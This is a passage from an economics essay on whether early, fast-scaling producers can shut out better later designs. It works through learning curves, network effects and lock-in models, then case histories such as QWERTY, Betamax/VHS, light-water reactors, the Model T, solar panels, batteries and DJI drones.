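The slow and fast races between A and B give opposite results. In the slow race, A has made only two robots when B arrives after a year. A's second robot costs $800,000 and B's first costs $700,000, so B's better design is also cheaper. In the fast race, unless B's design lag has shrunk in proportion to the faster production, A has made 1,024 robots by the time B arrives, and B's first robot, at $700,000, has to compete with A's latest at $107,000.

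Faster production can also let A build more robots before its knowledge reaches rivals. An engineer may take a year to change jobs and pass on what A has learned. If A doubles its output every 1.2 months, it will have moved ten doublings further down its learning curve by then. A also loses less knowledge to forgetting, because most of its experience is only a few months old.

That changes once the market is full. In the example where every robot lasts ten years, A sells almost nothing for the next nine and a half years. If A forgot as quickly as Lockheed, then by the time warehouses started replacing their robots, it would have only about 1% of its experience left and its costs would be about four and a half times as high. B could then compete on much more equal terms, if it had survived. If A had kept its knowledge in software and good records, its costs might hardly have risen.

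The better B's design is, the less experience B needs to match A's cost. On an 80% curve, a design that costs 10% less at equal experience needs 72% of A's experience. One that costs 30% less needs 33%, and one that costs half as much needs 12%. A can therefore shut out a modestly better design for a long time if it keeps its knowledge private, forgets little, and has learned skills of little use for making B's robot. When much of the knowledge leaks or fades, being early gives little protection. This may partly explain why Boulding and Christen found that pioneers ended up with higher costs than the firms that followed them.

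## Network effects and adoption that feeds on itself

Production experience makes a robot cheaper to build. With a network effect, past sales also make it more useful to own, because technicians and programmers tend to specialize in robots that many people use. B's better design then has to compete with both A's robot and the support already available for it.

### Arthur's model

The standard model of this process comes from Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Its best-known version is Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a single permanent choice. A technology is worth more to a buyer when more people have already chosen it. Apart from this effect, half the buyers prefer one technology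 and half prefer the other.

Suppose A and B launch their robots on the same day at the same price. Large warehouses prefer A's robot and small ones prefer B's. Each sale of either robot makes that model worth $1,000 more to later buyers.

| | Value of A's robot | Value of B's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Large warehouse | $12,500 + $1,000 for each earlier buyer of A's | $10,000 + $1,000 for each earlier buyer of B's |
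| Small warehouse | $8,000 + $1,000 for each earlier buyer of A's | $12,500 + $1,000 for each earlier buyer of B's |

B's design is better for this market as a whole. If both robots had the same number of earlier buyers, B's would be worth $1,000 more than A's to the average warehouse.

At first every large warehouse buys from A and every small one from B, so each arrival raises or lowers A's lead by one, as if by coin toss. This continues until one firm's lead is big enough to outweigh the preference of buyers who favor the other. A small warehouse prefers B's robot by $4,500, so it buys A's once A is five buyers ahead, and a large warehouse buys B's once B is three ahead.

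Suppose the first nine arrivals are large, large, small, large, large, small, large, large and large. A now has seven buyers and B has two. If the tenth warehouse is small, A's robot is worth $15,000 to it and B's $14,500, so it buys A's, as does every later warehouse of either size. If the first three arrivals had all been small, B would have won every sale from the fourth onwards.

Arthur calls these leads absorbing barriers because the market cannot come back once it reaches one. A, the worse design, takes over the market if it gets five ahead before B gets three ahead. With a fair coin, this happens 37.5% of the time, even though every buyer has made a sensible choice.

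A head start makes A less dependent on luck. If A has already sold two robots when B arrives, A's chance of winning rises to five in eight, and if A has sold five, it is certain to win.

A small subsidy can change the outcome only near the barrier. The small warehouse that arrived tenth would have bought B's robot with a subsidy of just over $500. After 100 more sales by A, the subsidy would have to exceed $100,000.

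That last figure also shows a weakness in the example. The tenth robot in a city may well lead a technician to open a business there, but the thousandth probably adds very little. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of popularity level off. If those benefits stopped growing at $2,000 in the example, each warehouse would always buy the robot that suited it, because no lead would be large enough to outweigh its preference.

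When the benefits level off, say at about 1,000 robots, B needs to reach that number but does not need to catch up with A. Starting from a single robot, this takes B more than eight years if its stock doubles every ten months, but only ten months if it doubles every month. Fast production can therefore help B even if A is a million robots ahead, provided that some warehouses will buy B's robot in the meantime.

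### Expectations and the cost of going first

The buyers in Arthur's model look only at past sales. A warehouse that will keep a robot for ten years also cares how many others will buy the same robot next year. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer point out that buyers often base their expectations of future sales on history, including past market shares, rather than on which product is better.

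In the 1980s, Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analyzed markets in which a product's value depends on the eventual size of its network. In such markets, several outcomes can be consistent with what buyers expect. If every warehouse expects A's robot to become standard, they all buy it and it does, but B's robot would have become standard if they had expected that instead. Buyers' rational foresight does not necessarily help the better design, and Arthur found that it can make lock-in worse.

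Even buyers who agree that B's robot is better may each want somebody else to go first. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied markets where an older product already has users and a new one can replace it only gradually. The first people to switch bear more than their share of the cost of being incompatible with everyone else. This can cause "excess inertia", where users fail to switch to a better product.

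Suppose a robot lasts ten years. B's robot is worth $2,000 a year more than A's if both have local technicians, but a robot without them costs its owner $5,000 a year in delays. A warehouse considering B's robot before anyone else has bought one expects to wait five years for technicians to arrive. It would be $3,000 a year worse off until then and $2,000 a year better off afterwards, for a net loss of $5,000. So it buys from A, and the next warehouse faces the same choice. If one of them had bought from B anyway, every warehouse that bought from B after the technicians arrived would have gained $20,000 over the life of its robot.

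The opposite mistake, "excess momentum", is also possible. Once new buyers choose B, technicians may stop servicing A's robots. New buyers have no reason to consider this loss to A's existing customers, so the market can switch to B even when this does more harm than good overall.

Farrell and Saloner also found that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. With a strong network effect, A could cut its price for a few months around B's launch, win enough extra users to keep B out, and then raise the price again. Dow, by contrast, had to keep up its tactics in the magnesium industry.

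### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that struck the paper jammed when a typist hit keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce jamming. Remington, the arms maker, took over production in 1873 and completed the QWERTY layout.

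QWERTY's early lead was small, with probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States in 1880. Rival typewriters without typebars did not need a layout that prevented jams. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, which had one row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

Teachers of touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, so new typists learned the layout they would find at work. A manufacturer could change a machine's keyboard cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

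David concludes that competition drove the industry to the wrong standard too early. The main evidence that it was wrong comes from a later layout, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. David cites 1940s US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard gained enough efficiency to cover the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the typing experiments in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. One of their objections to the Navy trial, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, is that Dvorak himself apparently helped oversee it. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page hosted by MIT, calls the Navy experiments biased at best.

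Earle Strong ran a more careful trial in 1956 for the General Services Administration, which manages supplies for the US government. *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Strong retrained a group of QWERTY typists on the Dvorak keyboard, and that they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. Strong then trained them further while a second, equally skilled group had extra training on QWERTY, to account for the speed that almost any typist gains with practice. The Dvorak typists showed no advantage. Dvorak's supporters reply that Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about Strong.

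Neither trial is good enough to rule out a small difference between the layouts. If Dvorak were 5% faster, a typist who spent 100 hours learning it would need about 2,000 hours of typing to recover them. That might suit someone at the start of a long career. An employer would be less keen to pay for the training since, as David notes, typists can take their skills to another job.

Computers later made it easier to switch. By 1985 the Apple IIc had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, so a Dvorak typist no longer needed a special machine. Few people have changed layouts since then, which would be surprising if Dvorak were 20% to 40% faster, as Apple's advertisements promised.

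The QWERTY story has been very influential despite this. According to Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), the *Harvard Law Review* used it to support a theory that pure luck decides who wins in markets. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also question whether it is the model case of an inferior standard. The keyboard's history is good evidence that a small early lead can settle a standard for more than a century, but it only weakly supports the claim that a much better design lost.

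### When lock-in is a mistake that someone could have fixed

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that people use stories like this one to support three different claims:

- **First-degree path dependence** means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, A's and B's robots are equally good, and warehouses happen to settle on A's.
- **Second-degree path dependence** means that people later regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. Warehouses settle on A's robot, and ten years later engineers discover that B's would have lasted twice as long.
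- **Third-degree path dependence** means that people knew, or could have found out, that another choice was better, had a workable way to get it, and still failed to do so.

Only third-degree path dependence is an error that can be remedied. If the outcome does no harm, there is nothing to remedy. If people learn what they needed to know too late, they could not have chosen better at the time, and switching afterwards may not be worthwhile. If switching is worthwhile and users still don't switch, the case becomes third-degree from then on.

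Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare. They discuss an example from Arthur's 1989 paper in which the first adopter gains 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B becomes better for everyone once more than 30 people have adopted it. If buyers know this and expect more than 30 adopters, they can all choose B from the start. If only one firm knows this, it can buy the rights to B, pay the first users to adopt it, and recover the money from later users. B's maker could do the same by selling its first robots at a loss.

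This remedy requires an owner who can raise the money and convince buyers that others will follow. It would not have worked well for a keyboard layout that any manufacturer could copy. As with the coal wagons, they also count the cost of arranging the change, so staying with the worse robot is not an error if organizing thousands of warehouses is too expensive. That is a sensible test for a government deciding whether to step in, but a better design can be shut out just as thoroughly in a second-degree case, when the evidence in its favour arrives too late.

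Their main counterexample is the contest between two home video recorders, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS. Arthur had reported the common view that Betamax was the better product. Sony began selling it in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. Its first tapes held only an hour. VHS used a larger cassette, which allowed more recording time at any given picture quality. The machines were otherwise much alike.

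RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine for $1,000 in the summer of 1977. Zenith, which sold Sony's machines under its own name, cut its price to $996, but VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months. A later entrant with the longer recording time that buyers wanted beat an early one despite a network effect. This is weaker evidence about mature markets, since most American homes still had no video recorder in 1977 and Sony's installed base was small compared with the sales to come.

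### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a stronger case for lock-in than the keyboard. Robin Cowan examined the history of reactor designs in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). In the 1950s, engineers were developing several kinds of reactor. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going, while other designs used heavy water, or gas and graphite. Nobody knew which would produce the cheapest electricity.

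The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, where a compact reactor mattered more than cheap power. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it adapted the naval technology and opened the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania in 1957. Westinghouse and General Electric, both naval contractors, then sold light-water plants at fixed prices in the 1960s and lost money on some of them. Each plant gave engineers more experience with the design. American support also helped it spread to Europe. France gave up its gas-cooled design at the end of the decade, but Canada kept developing heavy-water reactors.

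Light water, the reactor design with the most money and construction experience behind it, won even though it was not first to market. Britain's gas-cooled Calder Hall station was supplying electricity in 1956, a year before the light-water plant at Shippingport opened.

Cowan argues that another design might have served civilian users better if it had been developed equally. But no country built the alternatives on the same scale, so their costs at that scale remain unknown. Cowan later generalized the problem in a 1991 model, which Liebowitz and Margolis summarize. Each time a technology is used, it improves and users learn more about how good it is, so private buyers may stop trying the alternatives too soon. A central planner would experiment more, because later users benefit from what is learned in early trials. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would be a remediable error.

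### Laboratory tests

Laboratory experiments avoid the arguments over which product was better in historical cases, because the researcher decides which one is better. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) put 80 people in groups of four and had them choose repeatedly between two platforms that worked like marketplaces. Each group had two players of each of two types, like buyers and sellers, and players earned more on a platform with more of the other type and fewer of their own.

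In one version, each player earned 9 points per period after fees if all four chose the better platform, and 7 if all four chose the worse one. A player alone on either platform earned 1. The worse platform usually had a monopoly for the first five of 15 periods. After that, players could choose freely.

No group got stuck on the worse platform. According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, the better platform gained users more slowly when it cost more to join, but still reached 90% of the market after four periods. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) again found in *Competing Matchmakers* that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality.

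These experiments leave out much of what protects a first mover. Bozzo (2009) objected that the payoffs in the 2009 experiment do not allow for products that improve with use or an "ecosystem" that grows around them. The players could also see the payoffs and choose again in every period at no cost. Even after five periods on the worse platform, they had no equipment to replace or skills to relearn. The experiment therefore tested whether expectations alone could keep four people on the worse platform, and expectations are a much weaker obstacle than an installed base.

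Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students and got nearly the same result until they changed one payoff. A player who was on the worse platform with both players of the other type, but without the other player of their own type, now received 24 points before fees instead of 13. The players still did better with all four on the better platform than with all four on the worse one, and standard theory predicts that the change makes no difference. But the better platform's share fell below 30%, apparently because players who had once received the large reward kept trying to get it again.

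Heggedal and Helland also found that, other things equal, players were 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform if the worse one had begun with a monopoly. With the original payoffs, the effect was 9 points, though this estimate was less certain.

However, the groups failed to coordinate rather than getting locked in to the worse platform. By the final round with the altered payoffs, 27% of players were still changing platforms from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. The experiments therefore show that people can fail to agree on a better product, but they have not reproduced the QWERTY story, in which people settle on a worse one.

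### Quality in software and hardware markets

In *Does Quality Win?* (2009), Gerard Tellis, Eden Yin and Rakesh Niraj studied real markets in 19 categories of software, hardware and online services, such as word processors and spreadsheets. They measured quality using product reviews and compared its changes over time with changes in market share.

Both quality and network effects influenced market share, but quality mattered more. The top-selling product changed often, usually shortly after a change in which product was best. Network effects also strengthened the market's response to quality. This can happen because adoption can feed on itself for a latecomer too. Once enough people switch to B's robot because it works better, its growing network attracts others who would not have switched for quality alone.

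This is better evidence than the experiments provide about markets with real users and real switching costs, but reviews are an imperfect measure of quality. A reviewer may give a program credit for handling the most common file format, which partly reflects the program's popularity. Reviews also cover only products that reached the market. If a network effect discouraged B from launching its robot, or investors from funding it, B would not appear in the data.

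### How long an incumbent can hold off a better product

A firm with a better product can pay users to switch, but it may have to compete with an incumbent that can pay them to stay. *Dynamic Competition with Network Externalities* (Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel, 2013; final version 2020) models this contest. In each period, two firms set prices, then buyers choose between them and can switch at no cost. Buyers expect one another to choose the firm that won last time, unless the other firm's offer is worth taking even if no one else does.

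Suppose companies A and B rent robots to warehouses by the year, and A won last year, so warehouses expect it to win again. A robot is worth $12,000 a year more to a warehouse if all the others use the same kind. If only one year is left, B can win only if its robot, apart from this network benefit, is worth over $12,000 a year more than A's. With more years to come, B can afford to lose money now, because if it wins, warehouses will expect it to win again next year.

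Suppose B's robot is worth $5,000 more than A's and two years remain. Winning this year would let B earn $17,000 per warehouse next year, but would let A earn only $7,000. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, B will give up as much as $15,300 per warehouse to win this year, and A only $6,300. B can outbid A by $9,000, which is more than A's $7,000 advantage this year, so B wins both years.

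The advantage B needs depends on how many years remain and how much the firms value future profit:

| Years remaining | If a dollar next year is worth 25 cents today | If it is worth 90 cents today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 2 | $8,000 | about $4,300 |
| 3 | about $6,900 | about $2,000 |
| 5 | about $6,200 | about $500 |
| Very many | $6,000 | almost nothing |

When the contest has a known end, patient firms therefore make it easier for the better product to win. If it has no known end and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, B may still win, but A may instead hold the market forever, even if B's robot is worth as much as $9,600 a year more. In that second outcome, B believes A would win the market back at once, whatever the cost. B therefore sees no point in losing money to take the lead, and its belief is never tested.

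Faster production could shorten the time between rounds of competition, so firms would discount the next round's profit less. This lowers the quality advantage B needs to win a contest with a known end, but in an open-ended contest it widens the range of better robots that A might be able to hold off.

Halaburda and her colleagues found that when they replaced the network effect with switching costs and let firms offer new customers a different price, the better product always won if the firms were patient enough. With only switching costs to overcome, B can pay one warehouse to retrain its staff without convincing it that every other warehouse will switch too.

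When quality varied from year to year, the firm whose product was better on average was more likely to win, even in years when its product was worse. It had more reason to defend its position because it expected to make better use of that position later. A network effect can therefore shut out the design that is currently better, in favour of a firm that is likely to have the better product in future.

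Like the model in *Disruptive Timing*, this one leaves out durable equipment. If warehouses bought robots that lasted ten years, B would have to attract them gradually and pay the early ones for adopting before the others.

### Compatibility, converters and multihoming

All these obstacles shrink if a user of B's robot can benefit from A's network. If both robots use the same software, spare parts and technicians, each sale by A helps B's customers as much as A's own. In the example from Arthur's model, every warehouse would then buy the robot that suited it, no matter how far ahead A was.

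An adapter usually provides only part of this benefit. Suppose it gives users of each robot 90% of the benefit of every earlier sale of the other. A small warehouse then prefers A's robot only when A is 46 buyers ahead, instead of five, and a large one switches to B's when B is 26 ahead, instead of three. If A and B start together, the average number of sales before one of them takes over rises from 15 to about 1,200. The adapter delays a takeover, but B still loses if A is already 100 robots ahead and the benefits of popularity keep growing.

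Farrell and Klemperer argue that dominant firms probably choose incompatibility too often because it makes entry harder, and they favour policies that encourage compatibility. For example, a dominant robot maker has good reason to keep its software closed to a new entrant's robot, while the entrant would gladly open its own software.

Compatibility can also keep a rival firm in business while its own standard disappears. The makers of typewriters without typebars survived by offering QWERTY, which helped eliminate the Ideal keyboard. Similarly, B might sell a much better arm that runs on A's software. Little is lost if the arm was what made B's robot better, but if B's main improvement was its software, the better design has still been shut out.

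Multihoming, the use of several competing suppliers at once, lets users join B's network without leaving A's. It is easy when each product costs little, as with two messaging apps on one phone, and harder when a household would have to buy two video recorders. In a theoretical study described by Halaburda and her colleagues, Chen and Tse (2008) found that multihoming and differences in taste can let several platforms survive together.

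A large warehouse with fifty of A's robots could add one of B's without giving up A's technicians. In the earlier example, going first with B's robot cost $5,000 over ten years, so adding one would risk far less than the $250,000 at stake in replacing all fifty. If several warehouses in a city each added one, B's technicians might arrive well before the five years were up.

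## Industries in which production scaled fast

Ford's Model T, silicon solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and DJI's drones all went from small-scale production to a dominant share of their markets within a few decades. A rival's cars later overtook the Model T, while the other three still lead. In some of these markets, it is hard to tell whether a better design ever appeared.

### The Model T

Ford was the first company to make a good, cheap car in large numbers, though other companies had sold cars before it. When it introduced the Model T in 1908, more than half of the cars sold in the United States cost over $1,375, and a factory worker earned about $518 a year. *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025) compares the cars of that time to yachts today, which rich people own mainly for pleasure.

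Ford made 10,660 Model Ts in the first year of production and 170,211 in 1913, so its annual output doubled four times in about four years. In 1913 it also installed a moving assembly line, which within months cut the labor per chassis from 12.5 hours to 2 hours and 38 minutes. The next year Ford made 260,722 cars with 13,000 employees, while all other American car makers together made 286,770 with 66,350. The Model T's price fell by about half between 1909 and 1915, and by half again by 1921 after adjusting for inflation. Annual output passed two million in 1923.

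Ford had hardly any competition at the bottom of the market. Around 1913, 96% of the cars sold for less than $600 were Model Ts. Chevrolet brought out a car in 1915 at $490, the same price as the Model T, but Ford then kept cutting its price while Chevrolet raised its own. By 1921 Ford had about 60% of American car and truck sales and Chevrolet about 4%. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, Chevrolet's owner, later wrote that competing with Henry Ford head on "would have been suicidal" because only the US Treasury could have covered the losses.

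Yet six years later Ford stopped making the Model T, because General Motors had overtaken it.

Eli and colleagues cite the economic historian Daniel Raff, who argues that General Motors' Chevrolet roughly matched Ford's unit costs only in 1926 or 1927, some 13 years after Ford introduced the assembly line. Rivals could buy some of Ford's machines early on, but Ford's way of organizing production around them spread mainly after the First World War. Before Chevrolet caught up, it might have had the better design without anyone being able to tell, because it was making far fewer cars. Once the two firms' costs were close, buyers could compare the cars themselves.

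Ford had also changed the Model T very little. It offered no electric starter before 1919 and did not make one standard until 1926, and from 1914 to 1925 it sold the car only in black. The Chevrolet was not necessarily better for everyone, since the Model T was light, stood high above unpaved roads, and was simple enough for farmers to repair themselves. Half of all cars on American roads in 1926 were Fords. But someone replacing a first car might well want more comfort than someone who had never owned one.

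Abernathy and Wayne (1974), in *Limits of the learning curve*, argue that Ford was slow to replace the Model T because it was pursuing low costs. Ford had fitted its factories so closely to one car that it needed about a year to retool for the next one, the Model A. A firm that keeps lowering the cost of one product becomes less able to make a different one, or to respond when a rival does. They find the same pattern in aircraft and computers.

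Ford stopped production from May to November 1927, according to EBSCO's *American automobile industry 1920s*. But by 1929 the Model A was the best-selling vehicle in the country. Ford still had its name, its money and a network that had numbered some 9,400 dealers in 1923, so it could sell a new design after the old one had lost. Abernathy and Wayne nevertheless judge that overspecialization hurt the company in the long run.

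Ford's scale in Detroit gave it a smaller lead abroad than in the United States. Eli and colleagues collected newspaper advertisements from about twenty countries and found that the Model T cost roughly 20% to 150% more abroad than at home, partly because of tariffs and expensive local production. A foreign car maker therefore had a much smaller price gap to close than Chevrolet did.

### Solar panels

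Nearly all solar panels use wafers of crystalline silicon. The main alternative is thin film, a very thin layer of another semiconductor deposited on glass or a similar surface. Thin film needs far less semiconductor material, which made it look promising when purified silicon was expensive. Silicon panels usually turn more of the sunlight into electricity, which matters most on a small roof.

Silicon has won almost the whole solar panel market. Manufacturers shipped about 706 gigawatts of panels in 2025, according to *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), an annual industry survey by the German engineering association VDMA. About 98% were silicon and 2% were thin film. The average price was $0.09 per watt, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*.

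Panel prices have fallen by about 26.7% with each doubling of cumulative output, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026). In 2025, silicon shipments were about 49 times those of thin film. If silicon's lead in cumulative output were as large, it would be 5.6 doublings ahead. Thin film would then cost nearly six times as much as silicon, assuming that each technology's price fell at that rate with its own output alone and that the two would cost the same at equal cumulative output.

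Thin film could hardly sell 14 gigawatts a year at six times the price, so something in this calculation must be wrong. Makers of each technology probably learn some things from the other, since both kinds of panel need glass, frames and wiring. Thin film may also be cheaper to make at equal experience, and American tariffs on Chinese silicon panels have protected the largest thin-film producer. Like the alternatives to light-water reactors, thin film has never been tried at the winner's scale, so nobody knows what it would cost at that scale.

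Fraunhofer ISE notes that silicon panel manufacturers have also greatly reduced the amount of silicon they use per watt. This has eroded the saving that was thin film's main attraction.

Government subsidies for solar power helped the solar panel industry grow, and that growth may have favored the technology that was already easiest to produce. In *The two faces of market support* (2013), Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues studied nine panel makers around the world. Larger sales gave firms more money both to look for new technologies (exploration) and to get better at producing existing ones (exploitation), but firms with mature products had good reason to put a growing share of that money into production.

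Suppose a solar company spends $10 million a year on research and $10 million on production. After its market grows, it spends $15 million on research and $60 million on production. It does more research than before, but research has fallen from half of its spending to a fifth. A rival whose technology is not ready for mass production benefits much less from the growth because it has little to sell. Hoppmann and colleagues conclude that strong market growth may raise the barrier to entry for less mature technologies, and they warn governments against locking in the established one too early. Their nine case studies can show how this happens but not how much it affected thin film's share.

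Newcomers now also face a great deal of idle capacity. VDMA estimates that the world's factories could have produced 1,460 gigawatts of panels in 2025, about twice what they shipped. This resembles the sunk capacity that A used to keep B out, except that here many competing firms built it.

Better designs have succeeded more easily when they still used silicon. The leading type of cell, TOPCon, is fairly recent and displaced an older silicon design in a few years. It uses a different type of silicon wafer, but manufacturers could keep much of their existing equipment. VDMA's survey-based forecast is that tandem cells, which add a second light-absorbing material on top of silicon, will exceed 17% of the market by 2036. A new material might therefore do better as an addition to silicon than as a replacement for it. The forecast draws on 38 companies, many of which are in the silicon business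 and so know the technology well but have an interest in its future.

### Batteries

Sodium-ion batteries are a similar challenger to lithium-ion batteries, replacing lithium with sodium, a much more abundant element. Which is better depends on the use. Sodium-ion cells generally store less energy per kilogram, which is a serious drawback in a car but a minor one in a battery beside a power station.

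A challenger must beat a price that keeps falling. Suppose lithium-ion cells cost $50 per kilowatt-hour, and a start-up designs a sodium-ion cell that will cost $45. If lithium-ion's cumulative output doubles during the three years it takes to build the start-up's factory, and its cost falls by 20%, lithium-ion cells will cost $40 when the factory opens. The start-up needed to aim below $40 from the beginning, but investors who remember the old price may not realize this.

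Sodium-ion's advantage also depends on the price of lithium. If lithium accounts for $8 of the $50 and its price halves, sodium-ion loses $4 of its advantage. But rapid growth in lithium-ion production can outpace mining and raise the price of lithium, as it did in 2022, which makes sodium-ion more attractive. An early entrant that grows very fast can therefore make its own inputs more expensive and help a rival that does not need them.

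Sodium-ion batteries may also succeed through an established firm rather than a new one. CATL, the largest producer of lithium-ion cells, also makes sodium-ion cells, and much of the manufacturing equipment is similar. If CATL is the first to mass-produce sodium-ion cells, buyers may get the better design from the early leader.

### Drones

DJI, based in Shenzhen, was one of the first firms to sell civilian drones and has kept its lead for over a decade. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* puts its share at over 80% of the global commercial market and 90% of the American consumer market.

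In 2016 the American camera maker GoPro tried to enter the drone market with the Karma. DJI's competing drone cost $999 against the Karma's $1,099, flew 50% longer on a charge and could avoid obstacles. GoPro recalled the Karma after some lost power in flight, and later stopped making drones, citing poor margins. DJI was the first mover but also had the better product, so it did not win by shutting out a better design.

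SemiAnalysis attributes DJI's advantage to how quickly it could test new versions. GoPro appears to have designed its drone in California, sent the plans to manufacturers in China and waited several weeks each time for the result. DJI could get parts from factories in Shenzhen within hours. If DJI tested a new version every week and GoPro every four weeks, DJI would learn from 52 versions in a year and GoPro from 13.

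Fast production helped a latecomer compete with the first mover when it also shortened the latecomer's design lag. GoPro had access to Chinese factories too, but it was too far away to learn from them as quickly as DJI did. Quick prototyping therefore mainly helped DJI, the first mover, improve its own design, and GoPro, which entered later with a worse drone, fell further behind.

SemiAnalysis also says that DJI used its production capacity to oversupply Western markets and undercut every other major producer. That could have driven out a good design before it reached scale, but SemiAnalysis does not identify one, and its article calls for American industrial policy. People also disagree about what makes a drone better. The American government considers Chinese drones a security risk, so an agency might prefer a drone that flies less well but comes from a supplier it trusts.

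*Organizing Form, Experimentation, and Performance* (Bremner and Eisenhardt, 2021) compares the two ventures that pioneered civilian drones. One relied on a community of outside developers for its innovations, while the other developed them in-house. The in-house venture did better because a single firm could coordinate the work more easily when the product was complex and changing quickly. Both ventures had a head start, so being early cannot explain why one did better than the other.

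### Why most firms disappear at once

A young industry often attracts dozens or hundreds of firms, then loses most of them within a few years in what economists call a shakeout. Many firms entered the American car industry during the two decades before its shakeout. The number of car makers peaked at about 275, by one count in research by Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons, and by the Second World War a few firms dominated.

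In 1994, Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald proposed an explanation for why many firms leave a young industry as production grows. In their account, many firms enter with a basic way of making a new product. A later innovation lets firms produce on a much larger scale at lower cost, but only some master it. Those firms expand, the price falls, and the rest leave the industry.

Suppose forty firms each make 250 robots a year at a cost of $50,000 per robot. Four of them then find a way to make 5,000 a year each, at $35,000 per robot. Total output more than doubles, and the price falls to $42,000. The other 36 firms now lose $8,000 on every robot they sell, and they close unless they can soon master the new method.

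One of those 36 may have the best design. Suppose its robot is worth $5,000 more to buyers than the others, so it can charge $47,000. It still loses $3,000 on each sale. If it had mastered large-scale production, it could have made its robot for $35,000 and beaten the other four. Unless somebody buys or copies the design, it disappears when the firm does. For a better design, reaching large-scale production before the shakeout is therefore often more important than being first to market. A firm that enters ten years after the first mover can still be early enough if nobody has yet learned to produce on a large scale.

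In the 1994 model, all the small firms that will leave do so at once, when the price falls below a certain level. Beraja and Buera (2026), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, found that exit is usually more gradual when the number of firms is limited and each considers what the others will do. A small firm may keep operating at a loss in the hope that others will quit first. Entry can also surge shortly before the shakeout. A firm that enters then faces more large rivals but waits less time for the small ones to leave.

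Survival in these models depends largely on luck, since every small firm has the same chance of finding the innovation. Klepper thought size and experience mattered more. Suppose an engineer can cut the cost of a car by $100 with an idea that costs $1 million to develop. A firm that makes 50,000 cars a year recovers the money in a little over ten weeks, while one that makes 1,000 needs ten years. Large firms therefore do more to reduce their costs, which makes them larger still. Early entrants have had more time to grow, so they have the advantage when prices fall. Klepper and Simons found that early entrants survived at higher rates in several industries with sharp shakeouts, including cars, tires and televisions.

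Experience from before entry also helped. In *Dominance by Birthright* (2000), Klepper and Simons found that American television manufacturers that had previously made radios tended to enter earlier, survive longer and win larger market shares. They already knew how to build receivers and had dealers to sell them. Part of the apparent advantage of entering television early therefore came from having been in radio, and a latecomer with the right background can have that advantage too.

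### Should a young firm scale early?

The success of Facebook and Uber is weak evidence that a start-up facing a shakeout should grow as fast as possible. Advocates of "blitzscaling" cite both companies when they give this advice, but, like the early studies of pioneers, they draw on survivors and leave out the companies that failed.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale*, studied a much larger group of firms and weighed two risks against each other. A start-up that waits to scale gives rivals time to imitate it, while one that scales early may commit its money to an idea before finding out whether customers want it. Companies don't announce when they begin to scale, so Lee and Kim treated a start-up as scaling once it first advertised a job for a manager or a salesperson (Strategic Management Society, *Ready to scale your startup*).

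Start-ups that scaled within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, Knowledge at Wharton reports. Researchers Lee and Kim found no sign that early scaling made up for this with more successful acquisitions or stock market listings. Lee had previously followed investors' advice to grow quickly at a start-up, which then collapsed.

The extra risk was highest for platform companies, which connect groups of users such as drivers and passengers. This is surprising because platforms have network effects, which are the usual argument for scaling quickly. One explanation is that growth does not make a platform more attractive if its rules or prices are wrong, and these are harder to change once many users depend on them. Users may also be willing to leave an early platform for a better one, as in Hossain and Morgan's experiments.

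However, start-ups choose when to scale. Those with impatient investors or inexperienced founders might scale earlier and fail more often, in which case waiting would not have saved them. Hiring for a first sales job is also a very different commitment from building a factory. The result is better evidence against expanding before the product is ready than against expanding quickly once it is ready.

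*Move Fast and Break Things* (2023) examines the American market for LED light bulbs from 2010 to 2017 to find when launching new products faster helps firms already in the market win acceptance. Speed helped firms with more pioneering experience slightly more. It also seemed more useful in parts of the market where the technology was still uncertain, perhaps because firms learned from each launch.

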